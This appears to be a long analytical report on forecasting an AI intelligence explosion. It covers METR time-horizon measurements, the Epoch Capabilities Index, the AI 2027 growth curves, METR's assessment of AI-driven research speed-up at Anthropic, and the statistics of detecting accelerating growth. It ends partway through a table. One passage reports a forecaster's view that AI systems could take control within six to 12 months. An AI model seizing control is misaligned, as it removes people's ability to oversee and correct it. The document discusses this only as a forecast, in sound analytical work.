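The last column is an exact hyperbola with p = 2, because its reciprocal falls by 0.02 every month. It reaches infinity in month 5, when the system stops making mistakes on these tasks. Ord compares this infinity to one in an early mathematical description of the edge of a black hole, which physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

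### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress has the same weakness. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each system's time horizon, the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

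success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon (the value of t at which the success rate is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter than h. If β is 0.6, it is about a tenth of h, so a system with a ten-hour horizon at 50 per cent has a horizon of about one hour at 80 per cent.

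A ten-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system can work alone, as one of the measure's main developers clarified in a note for METR (2026). AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from contractors who were new to each problem, and an employee who already knew the code would often need less time.

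Ord considers the time horizon somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's collection, at any length, with perfect reliability. It might still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas, and another system might solve harder problems with much less computing power. Ord also doubts that a longer horizon would by itself shorten the generation time, since the horizon measures a duration and not a speed. So even a time-horizon curve that headed for infinity would be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

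### One break or a rising growth rate?

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to the data, and the exponential fit best by a wide margin. The pace has increased since then. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), published in January 2026, gave new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170.

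| Period | Doubling time with the old tasks (days) | Doubling time with the new tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

(The new series uses old estimates for systems from before 2023.)

The doubling time falls with each later starting date. Steady acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single speed-up around 2024, because the three periods overlap. If growth sped up only then, the period since 2024 would contain only fast growth, the period since 2023 would also include a year of slow growth, and the period since 2019 would include five.

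If the trend broke just once, horizons will keep doubling every 89 days, but if growth is hyperbolic, each doubling will take less time than the last, say 10 per cent less.

| Time from now | Increase with steady 89-day doublings | Increase if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17 times | 32 times |
| 2 years | about 290 times | about 80,000 times |
| 2 years and 5 months | about 960 times | infinite |

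After a year, the two paths differ by less than a factor of two. METR's estimate of a single recent system's horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so another year of data might not show which path progress is following.

A plausible cause of a single break is that, around 2024, AI companies began to rely much more on reinforcement learning for tasks with answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. A new training method can raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. However, a series of such methods, arriving at shorter and shorter intervals, would look like Hanson's growth modes and could still lead to a singularity.

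### Is the acceleration in the ruler?

Some of the increase came from METR's choice of tasks. With the new set, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models had not changed. Lowering the early values and raising the later ones made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

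Human time may also be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from three to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, so its successors' horizons would have grown unusually fast through this range even if their ability improved steadily.

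The uneven scale can't explain the growth afterwards. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. It doubled about every 3.7 months on the harder part of the scale, still much faster than the old pace of seven months.

Estimates for the newest systems are the least reliable. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on older ones. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, then examined how other choices affect the estimates, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours:

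| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use a different but reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower, at about 7 hours |
| Cap the length of every task at 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results on easy tasks improve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. Its occasional failures on these tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which raised its estimated success rate on hard tasks.

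Errors like these have little effect on the long-run trend. A 30 per cent overestimate equals about half a doubling. Two years of growth at 89 days per doubling contain more than eight doublings, so removing half of one raises the doubling time only to about 95 days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) similarly found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, even though the horizons themselves changed much more.

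Whether growth is accelerating depends on how the most recent growth compares with earlier growth. At an apparent doubling time of 89 days, horizons double only about twice in six months. If the newest system's true horizon is 30 per cent below its estimate and the earlier system's estimate is accurate, the doubling time over those six months is really about 119 days. The data can therefore be strong evidence that horizons have grown exponentially since 2024 while providing little evidence about whether the growth rate is still rising.

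### Above 16 hours

METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. Estimating the task length at which a system fails half the time requires many tasks that the system fails, and the best systems now complete most of the collection. No task is longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, only five have lengths based on people who completed them, and METR estimated the rest. A curve heading for infinity would pass through the range above 16 hours, so the measure becomes unreliable where it would be most informative.

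METR released harder tests in November 2026, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The AI systems did worse when success required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

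These results make it harder to use time horizons to predict how well AI will choose what to investigate in AI research. Such choices require judgement, and it can take months to learn whether they were good. Time horizons on coding tasks could keep growing exponentially while AI's ability to make these choices improved much more slowly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results on many tests into a single score, without using human task times. By Epoch's figures, the best score began to rise faster around April 2024 and has since increased by about 14 to 16 points a year.

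The ECI behaves like a logarithm of computing power, so a linear rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that a system gains about 6.5 points each time the computing power used to train it is multiplied by e (about 2.72), or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the index's steady rise implies that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year.

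Steady growth in the usual inputs can explain the index's pace since 2024 without feedback from AI or any increase in the growth rate. The same paper cites estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 a year, which would add 16 to 18 points to the index, slightly more than its actual yearly gain.

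Two straight lines that meet in 2024 describe progress on the ECI better than a curve that keeps getting steeper. But the index can't rule out a recent acceleration, because researchers build it mainly from released models and it doesn't cover systems that companies still use only internally.

### The curve in *AI 2027*

The most influential forecast to assume super-exponential time horizons was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. Their timeline model included both an exponential curve and a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. In the basic growth equation, the second curve has a p of about 1.15.

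They expected growth to become faster than exponential partly because people can work on projects of almost any length. An AI system that could fully replace them would therefore have an unlimited horizon, which steady doublings would never reach. They also argued that longer tasks add fewer new skills. A system that can manage a one-month project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-month one, whereas a system limited to one-minute tasks may lack many of the skills needed for two-hour ones.

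The blogger titotal objected that the assumed shape of the growth curve largely determined the result. To see why, suppose that the first doubling takes four and a half months and the target is a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Starting horizon | Months to the target with steady doublings | Months to the target if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33 | 24 |
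| 1 second | 86 | 39 |

A starting horizon 3,600 times shorter delays the target by more than four years on the exponential curve, but by only 15 months on the curve with shrinking doubling times. On the latter curve, every finite target is reached within 45 months, whatever the starting point. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the assumed rate of shrinkage and very little on how capable AI is today, and the data available in 2025 gave little support for any particular rate.

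Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms of the model but defended the expectation that doublings would eventually get easier. The group later replaced it with the AI Futures Model, in which the time horizon depends on effective compute and AI gradually takes over more of the research that raises it. This is an improvement because the acceleration now comes partly from a mechanism that people can check. But the model still lets later doublings become easier, and no one can measure how much easier when the longest test tasks take 30 hours.

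Ord's point about reliability also weakens the conceptual argument, because the horizon could reach infinity even if no system could replace every researcher. The argument for a bend may be right about the measure and still be weak evidence about the growth of AI as a whole.

### What AI companies report

A more direct approach is to measure how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that these systems can't yet design and build their own successors without people.

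*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several of the companies' figures. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in research, Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

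All of these point the same way, but none measures the speed of progress. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's figure measures cost, and a 100-fold increase can still be a small amount if it started near zero. The increase does suggest that researchers find the tools worth paying for.

Surveys address the question more directly but are less trustworthy. Technical workers told METR in early 2026 that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Such estimates can be badly wrong. A 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI tools made them less productive.

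### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

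METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about this figure. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom made advances entirely on its own. In informal polls, some employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because a faster engineer does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

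METR's estimate of a 1.9-times speed-up was higher than Anthropic's own earlier estimates. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the company had estimated at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report and 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 doesn't by itself show that progress accelerated, because these are partly different measurements of the same period. METR's estimate was higher than the one for Haiku because it included newer, unreleased models.

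Based on the released models alone, thezvi thinks one could argue for a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace. He doesn't find this credible once the unreleased internal models are included. If he is right, the growth rate has risen more than once since 2023. The evidence for this is a handful of recent data points that outsiders can't examine.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR said the figure could be too high because Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like acceleration. METR also thought the figure could underestimate future progress if automating more research tasks sped up progress again. METR saw no major obstacle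 to continued progress over the next 12 months, but its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

### Why real work looks slower

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between forecasts of AI progress and AI's performance on real work is widening. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend implied. By contrast, thezvi thinks METR's findings put progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

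They can both be right about their own data. Tests tend to use tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and AI improves fastest on those. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when an automatic check does.

Naam's evidence has its own bias, because employees choose what to give the AI. As a system improves, they give it harder jobs and check it less, so its success rate at a given task length can stay flat even while it becomes more useful. The data also cover only four months at one company. Still, the slow growth in real work is a good reason not to infer faster research directly from rising test scores.

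*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only narrow capabilities. AI could therefore improve at an accelerating rate in optimising code and solving mathematical problems while its usefulness in most jobs grew steadily. In that case, economic data would not show the acceleration in narrow capabilities, and test scores would not show that broad capabilities were growing without accelerating.

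### How strong would the feedback have to be?

Faster research isn't enough for hyperbolic growth, since each advance may also be harder than the last. In the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. This is the same as p staying above 1 while the acceleration lasts.

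They find that the condition holds when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

They set the first number, the returns to research (r), to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last number, the effect of greater efficiency on the ECI, is 6.5. The middle number, the effect of one ECI point on research productivity, would then have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

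To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. If AI now makes research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). To meet the condition, it would have had to rise about 12-fold over those 16 points. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough, though it was probably strengthening.

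The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is less secure than it looks. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and a twofold gain would give only 4 per cent per point. But the threshold could be too high as well. The paper lists other estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and putting them into its formula changes the result:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r, if research effort triples | Gain needed per ECI point |
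|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent would be enough. If research effort has also grown faster than threefold, as OpenAI's spending on AI coding suggests, r falls and the threshold rises again. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

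In a 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration a very loose first draft. They could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration because they found no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck.

METR's findings at Anthropic, published two months after the paper, support the view that the feedback is getting stronger, but a doubling of the pace doesn't show that the feedback has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, even if its growth hadn't sped up, and the condition is about what would happen if that growth stopped. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI if the number is above 1, and its effects fade if the number is below 1. Progress can be fast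 while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that extra agents and computing power will bring increasing repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. This prediction can't be tested without specifying a scale for measuring progress. The ECI has grown linearly since 2024, but that growth already corresponds to a tenfold increase in effective compute every year.

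Even feedback above the threshold could produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI is likely to speed up some parts of model development more than others, and the slower parts would hold back the rest, like the weak links in an automated economy. Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. While such gains last, the measured growth rate rises just as it would at the start of hyperbolic growth.

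## How can a change be forecast when no past data resemble it?

A year of faster progress at one AI company could be the start of hyperbolic growth, a spurt that ends when the easy gains run out, or a single step up to a new steady pace. All three possibilities fit the past data. Anyone who chooses between them by extending a curve assumes that the process behind the data will stay the same. That assumption is safe for a tide table, because the moon's orbit hardly changes. It is much less safe for AI research, because the event being forecast is a regime change, a change in the process that generates the data. Software would replace people in the feedback loop, and all the data so far come from a time when people were still in it.

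### Why a good fit does not protect a forecast

The economist Robert Lucas (1976) described the problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. In earlier decades, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists concluded that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But the relation held only while workers and firms did not expect the extra inflation. Once they expected it, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time. The general lesson, known as the Lucas critique, is that a relation can fail when conditions change, however well it fitted past data.

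Technology forecasts have the same problem. In Jones's equation, progress depends on the number of researchers, and until now population, schools and budgets have determined that number. The table compares two imaginary technologies, both with λ = 1, that have improved at the same steady rate for decades.

| | Technology X | Technology Y |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Past growth in researchers | 5% a year | 8.3% a year |
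| Past growth in technology | 6.9% a year | 6.9% a year |
| p once software does the research on fixed compute | 1.28 | 0.8 |
| Growth after that | Hyperbolic | Slower than exponential |

A forecaster with only past data on the technologies would fit the same exponential to both. The curve would fit perfectly, but its forecast would be wrong in both cases.

One approach is to estimate the parameters that determine the curve, in this case λ and β, and calculate the new path from them, as Chan and colleagues do. This works only if λ and β stay the same after the change. They may not, because a million copies of one AI system could duplicate each other's work far more than a million people would, or coordinate far better.

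The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why economic forecasts fail, in books such as *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999). In their account, the most damaging changes are shifts in a long-run average, such as a lasting rise in the growth rate. Suppose growth has averaged 2 per cent, and a model predicts that half of any departure from that average will disappear each year. If growth jumps to 6 per cent and stays there, the model then predicts 4 per cent every year, which is 2 points too low. The crude rule that next year's growth will equal this year's misses the jump by 4 points but is correct afterwards. A model with better theory and a better fit to past data can therefore forecast worse than a crude one.

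When nothing has changed, the crude rule carries each year's noise into its next forecast, so the variance of its errors is twice that of a forecast from the true average. It also can't predict a break, only recover after one. If growth is hyperbolic, its forecasts are always too low, because growth is higher each year than the year before. With p = 2, the forecast is about one percentage point too low when infinity is ten years away and 17 points too low when it is three years away.

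### Acceleration that noise can hide

A process can also accelerate smoothly and look steady for a long time. On a hyperbola with p = 2, output grows at 2 per cent a year 50 years before it would become infinite, and at 2.5 per cent ten years later. Over those ten years, output rises by 25 per cent, compared with 22 per cent if growth had stayed at 2 per cent.

If growth also varies randomly by about one percentage point a year, which is no more than usual for the world economy, chance alone would typically move total output by about 3 per cent over ten years. That is more than the gap between the two curves. The table shows how long the rise in the growth rate takes to stand out from this noise. A standard error is the typical size of the trend that chance alone would produce, and statisticians usually look for a trend of about two standard errors.

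| Years elapsed | Years left | Growth rate | Rising trend, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 30 | 3.3% | 1.8 |
| 30 | 20 | 5% | 4.6 |

On average, the trend reaches two standard errors after 21 years, with 29 left. The calculation doesn't depend on the unit of time, so if growth started at 2 per cent a month, with one point of noise a month, an observer would need 21 of the 50 months to reach the same threshold.

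### How many improvements would reveal acceleration?

Li and colleagues worked out the best anyone could do in an idealised version of this problem. As in their calculations of the singularity date, progress consists of separate ideas that arrive at random, and each multiplies A by the same factor. The average wait for the next idea stays constant if progress is steady, but shrinks by the same percentage with each idea if progress is accelerating.

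Their observer, who sees each idea as it arrives and knows both the starting pace and how strong any acceleration would be, is well placed to detect it. The observer decides once, after a fixed number of ideas, whether the pace is accelerating, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction. The results below use Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β and a starting rate that would double A in 4.5 months. The last column is calculated from the size and number of the ideas.

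| Effect of each idea on A | Ideas needed | Average wait for a decision (months) | Average time left (months) | Increase in A by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 3.6 times |
| Adds 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 17 times |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 512 times |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 100,000 times |

If each idea doubles A, the observer can announce the acceleration only after research has become more than ten times as fast. In the bottom row, about eight days remain.

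Small ideas give earlier warning. The first few waits are almost the same length whether or not progress is accelerating, so they provide little evidence. Later waits differ more, and the total evidence grows roughly as the cube of the number of ideas. For small ideas, the number needed at a 5 per cent error rate is about

n = 3.2/ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the amount that each idea adds to the logarithm of the pace. If ideas are an eighth as large on this scale, the observer needs four times as many. Four times as many ideas of an eighth the size amount to half as much progress, so the decision comes sooner.

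Real observers would do worse. Li and colleagues estimate, but don't prove, that someone who didn't know the starting pace would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of ideas is enough, because the acceleration could always be too weak to detect with that many. An observer who repeats the test after every idea gets more chances to raise a false alarm, so the 5 per cent limit no longer holds.

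Counting ideas is difficult too. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Li and colleagues note that these fell into 372 families of related results. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Whether the release contained 722 advances, 372 or far fewer depends on what counts as an idea. Outsiders who follow AI research usually see only a few model releases a year, and a less detailed record of the same progress can never support a better test than a more detailed one.

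### Why the date stays uncertain

Getting closer to the singularity doesn't make its date easier to predict in relative terms, even for someone who knows every parameter. In Li and colleagues' model, each new idea speeds up the process by a fixed factor but otherwise leaves it unchanged. If each idea doubles A and the next doubling will take a month on average, the singularity is on average 4.2 months away, with a 90 per cent chance of being between 2.1 and 7.1 months away. Once the next doubling will take a week on average, the same numbers apply in weeks. The range shrinks in absolute terms, but its far end is always about three times as distant as its near end.

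This matters for any response that takes a fixed time to prepare. Li and colleagues calculate that, for a 95 per cent chance of having a 12-month response ready in time, preparation must begin while the next doubling still takes at least 5.6 months on average. The example starts at 4.5 months, which is already too late for that target and gives an 86 per cent chance.

Uncertainty about r spreads the dates much further, because the wait in the smooth equation, 1/(g(p−1)) for a starting growth rate g, grows without limit as r approaches 1. With β and the starting rate as before, the wait is about a year and a half if r is 1.39, more than five years if r is 1.1, and 54 years if r is 1.01.

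Long waits become rarer only slowly. The wait exceeds a long time t only if p−1 is below 1/(gt), and the chance of this halves each time t doubles. Under the distribution for r that Li and colleagues use as an illustration, r is at or below 1 in 26 per cent of cases, with no singularity. Combining this with their figures for the other cases gives a 63 per cent chance of a singularity within five years, about 6 per cent between five and ten years, and about 5 per cent after ten years. These figures are based on full automation from the start and a constant r.

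More data should reduce the uncertainty on average, but the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, pointed out to a reader that another year of data could increase it. If progress looked slower, the probability would spread over later years, when the group expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly too.

All these calculations assume that p stays the same. Ord shows that without such an assumption, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. For example, if dA/dt = A² until A reaches a million and growth then continues at a constant percentage rate, anyone who measures p below a million will find a value of 2, but A will never become infinite in finite time. If instead dA/dt = A up to a million and A²/1,000,000 above it, measurements below a million will give a p of 1, but A will have a singularity.

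Ord still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He also recommends looking at whether p is rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can shrink. But near the borderline, tiny differences in p lead to completely different futures, and measurements of AI progress are too rough to detect those differences.

### Which past should count?

If the growth curve isn't enough to forecast a change, forecasters have to decide what other evidence to trust. Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. Hanson held that people should forecast unfamiliar events with concepts that have already worked on familiar ones, because a theory made for one unprecedented event is hard to check. His forecast therefore starts from the growth modes of hunting, farming and industry.

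This method's weakness is that it relies on only three cases. In Hanson's preferred fit, growth sped up by factors of 150, 250 and 140. If these were random draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the next speed-up would have a 95 per cent chance of lying between about 36 and 840. Hanson's doubling time for the industrial era is 6.3 years, so output would then take between three days and nine weeks to double.

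Nearly all of this forecast's precision comes from putting animal brains in the same series as farms and factories. The factor of 150 compares growth among human hunters with the growth of animal brains. Without it, only two transitions remain, and the same calculation gives a doubling time of anywhere from half an hour to 20 years. The method is more useful as a warning that growth can change by a large factor than as a guide to the size or date of the next change.

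Yudkowsky objected that past data don't show which cases are relevant. A forecaster could compare advanced AI with the industrial revolution, the arrival of human beings or an ordinary new technology, and get a different forecast each time. Yudkowsky preferred to model causes, and his argument is close to the Lucas critique. Past researchers improved their tools, but their brains stayed nearly the same. An AI system that improved AI would be improving the researcher, so he expected the old curves to stop applying.

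Human ancestors' brains grew roughly three- to fourfold over a few million years. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that this growth is hard to reconcile with steeply diminishing returns to better brains. But natural selection works very differently from a research team, and much of what people can do comes from knowledge they built up long after brain size stopped increasing. The example also doesn't provide a value for r or a date.

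Yudkowsky's account makes one testable prediction. In 2008 he argued that a process that feeds on itself should either fizzle out or explode, because only a narrow range of returns would produce anything in between. The basic growth equation supports him, since only p = 1 gives steady growth. But scarce computing power, unautomated tasks and minimum generation times all make a middle course more likely. Progress at about twice the old pace, with people still directing the work, is such a middle course, although the closed loop he described doesn't exist yet.

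Christiano forecasts from causes already visible in the historical record, and he sees two easy routes to hyperbolic growth. In the first, an economy with plenty of energy grows in proportion to its size even if technology doesn't improve, so p is 1. If a larger economy also improves its technology, p rises above 1 by an amount that depends on how fast the returns to technology diminish. The second route requires returns to research as good as those in computing, but no physical expansion. He expects that AI could make growth accelerate sharply by either route.

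This argument shares the problems of the historical data, but it leads to a testable prediction. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. On a hyperbola with p = 2, output doubles between eight and four years before the singularity, and the doubling that takes one year starts two years before it. That leaves two years of warning between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling. A new growth mode in Hanson's style could give almost no warning. If a new activity doubled every two weeks, it would go from 1 per cent of the economy to half of it in about three months.

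A four-year doubling requires growth of 19 per cent a year, and the world economy is growing far more slowly than that. Yet according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now thinks that AI progress is on course to become very rapid soon, and that AI systems could take control within six to 12 months. The two views can be consistent, because software can improve much faster than factories can expand. But if both are right, the four-year doubling of output won't come in time to serve as a warning about AI.

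### Forecasts made in 2026

The AI Futures Project combines several of these methods, and its forecast dates have moved a great deal within a year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

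In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) tested the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. A later update raised this to about 75 per cent. At a steady 65 per cent, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Checking old predictions this way is useful, but the new dates assume that progress will stay at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, which is imagined and changes over time.

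By August the group had become less confident in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and the method assumes that this gain keeps doubling at a steady rate. This avoids relying on a target horizon that might be infinite, but it requires a reliable measure of how much faster programmers have become.

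The largest revision came after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. At that point, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They compared several methods:

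| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the gains in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

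The agreement between the methods provides less support than it seems to, because they share much of their evidence. METR's report influenced the revision most, and most of the other inputs also come from inside Anthropic. Staff estimates of their own productivity gains may be far too high. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the average estimate doubled within a few months.

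The last row depends on the estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues infer this from METR, which attributed about 80 per cent of the extra pace to AI. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the total speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer, not just Anthropic. If AI caused 80 per cent of that speed-up too, its contribution would be only about 1.3 times, which is the top of the range that thezvi says the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

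To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

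In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. If the model has the right structure, keeping only the simulations that match this speed-up is the right way to learn from it. But if the model gave such a low probability because it left something out, the surviving simulations may match the past year for the wrong reasons. The result is also sensitive to what the simulations must match. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast date moved later.

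Forecasters elsewhere give very different dates, partly because they forecast different events. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, asks about two milestones that sound easier, but its "general AI system" must also handle a physical assembly task. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, gives no single date.

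| Forecast | Event | Date or range |
|---|---|---|
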